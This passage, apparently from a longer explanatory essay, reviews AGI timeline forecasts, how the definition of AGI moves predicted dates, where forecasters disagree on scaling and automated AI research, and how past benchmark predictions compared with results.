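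An uncertain estimate about one company therefore moved their dates a great deal. The group had also revised its forecasts in the other direction when the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier models had. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) found that other forecasters similarly mostly shortened their timelines in 2023 and 2024, lengthened them in 2025 and shortened them again in 2026.

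### How definitions can move a date by decades

The same person can expect weakly general AI in 2028 and the institute's AGI in 2050 without contradiction. Metaculus's weaker definition requires a single system to do four things:

1. Hold a typed conversation well enough to pass for a person.
2. Work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to.
3. Score as well as a good student on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam.
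4. Learn to explore an old video game within 100 hours of play.

A system could do all this and still be a poor lawyer. The institute's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so it is met only when AI surpasses strong professionals in the last of them. If AI surpasses strong accountants in 2029, lawyers in 2033 and diplomats in 2050, AGI arrives in 2050.

The word "every" also makes the forecast outcome much less likely. Suppose there are 300 such occupations, and AI has a 99% chance of surpassing strong professionals in each by 2040. If these outcomes were independent, the chance of surpassing them in all 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The true figure would be higher, because an advance that helps with one occupation usually helps with others, but it could still be far below 99%.

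*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job. The 69-year gap is therefore hard to justify, and it suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording of the question.

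None of these definitions matches the forecast about public data. Metaculus's weaker definition involves no science beyond school mathematics. Its stronger definition requires robotics, but 80,000 Hours points out that it doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific insights. The institute's definition covers the work of mathematicians and theoretical physicists but excludes mainly physical work, so it is a poor guide to laboratory science. It also allows developers to use private data or an entirely new method. Someone could therefore expect AGI by 2030 and still reject both the narrow and broad claims.

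### Where forecasters disagree

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Much of the disagreement concerns the premises behind the forecast about public data.

Some people doubt that scaling can continue. Sutskever expects data to limit pretraining, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord said in 2026 that he expected appreciable slowing from 2027. Todd, however, argued in March 2025 that pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference-time computation and better software for agents would all continue to bring gains through 2028. A shortage of text in 2028 would be a serious problem for forecasts based on pretraining, but much less so for forecasts based on models learning from their own attempts.

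The forum essay *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* rejects the transfer premise, arguing that models can't learn from video the way language models learn from text, and that more data or computation won't fix this. Results levelled off early in Hwang's experiment with raw video, which fits that view, although V-JEPA 2 did learn something about physics from video.

Other critics doubt that language-model methods can produce understanding. In September 2026, LeCun called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, mainly because he thinks they learn too little about the physical world. The same month, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. The UK AI Security Institute reports that experts are divided between those who think continued scaling will be enough and those who think AI needs fundamentally new methods. It mostly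 interviewed experts in the first group, so its report doesn't represent the whole field.

Someone who doubts the current method could still expect AGI soon. OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018, and systems based on the same approach won olympiad gold in 2025. If LeCun's alternative works, it could advance as quickly, especially since researchers now have far more computing power. So a critic who expects AGI to be decades away also needs a reason to think a better method will take a long time to find.

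Forecasters with the earliest dates usually expect reinforcement learning, or AI systems that do AI research, to remove these limits. Silver and Sutton argue for learning from experience. In Lifland and colleagues' model, AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI that speeds it up further. A shortage of human text might not stop this, because automated researchers could look for methods that need less of it.

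How fast that happens depends greatly on what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, which includes the judgement to choose experiments worth running. In a typical run of its model that matches METR's estimate, AI systems already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. The agents that Kirgis's and Lee's teams tested showed much worse judgement. Both findings could be compatible with a large speed-up if people at Anthropic still choose the experiments and AI does most of the rest, but then human judgement would soon limit further acceleration.

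Kokotajlo and a colleague use the same forecasting model but disagree about when AI will fully automate coding. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's intuition is that recent progress in coding agents will lead to full automation in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while his colleague's is that it will take longer.

Very little of the disagreement over dates concerns the sufficiency premise. The institute excludes occupations that are mainly physical, and most AI research needs only computers, so an early date from either source is weak evidence that AI will soon match experts in laboratory science.

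Forecasters who agree on how fast benchmark scores will rise can still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI's post *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize. Erdil has argued for AGI timelines of several decades, while Lifland's median at the time of their exchange was around 2031. An important difference between them is how closely they think benchmarks track progress towards AGI, so Lifland would see rapid gains on a mathematics test as stronger evidence of that progress than Erdil would.

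### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have more often underestimated benchmark scores than overestimated them, though there are exceptions.

| Question | Forecast made | Median forecast or probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2022 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Around the start of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
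| Cybench (cybersecurity) score, end of 2025 | Around the start of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) score, end of 2025 | Around the start of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard score, 2026 | November–December 2025 | 14% | At least 33% |

The olympiad figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which reviews a tournament with 169 participants. The three forecasts for the end of 2025 come from a survey of 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Epoch AI found that respondents predicted most benchmark scores well but expected three leading AI companies to have $16 billion in annualised revenue, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

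LiveCodeBench Pro Hard is a benchmark of difficult competitive programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

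However, a commenter under the institute's post points out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve at least five of 15 about one time in twenty, so luck could explain some of the difference. Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight of 15. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for that score.

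The largest surprise was the progress in mathematics. Murphy and colleagues reported a median forecast of 60% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. If the chance were the same every year from 2026, it would be about 6% for 2026. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted this progress. Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

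Todd wrongly expected benchmark scores to rise by about the same number of points each year. He learned that on many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so steady progress looks slow at first and then very fast.

### What these errors mean for longer forecasts

Past forecasts give good reason to expect scores on tests with checkable answers to rise faster than the typical expert predicts. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple program that extended existing trends. The experts' latest forecasts may also be too slow. In spring 2026, their median forecast was that a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2030. During the survey, METR found that a model could complete, with 80% success, tasks that take people 3 hours and 6 minutes. Even if this task length doubled only once a year, it would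 reach eight hours in autumn 2027.

It is much less clear how far to move a 2050 forecast for AGI. Problems in the olympiad, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench all have answers that can be checked, and reinforcement learning works best on such problems. A forecaster who failed to foresee that one advance in reinforcement learning would have been wrong about all three, so the errors are not independent reasons to expect AGI sooner. A company training a model can't check a diplomat's or research director's decisions in the same way, and may not know for years whether they were good.

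Short-term accuracy has also been a poor guide to whose long-term views to trust. In the survey of 421 people, those who expected machines to surpass workers at every task by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about the risk of human extinction.

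Some of the boldest predictions can soon be tested. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's forecast that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027, and gives it about a 6% chance. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher or a deliberate slowdown, that will be strong evidence against Lifland and colleagues' forecast, but only weak evidence about a median forecast of 2050.
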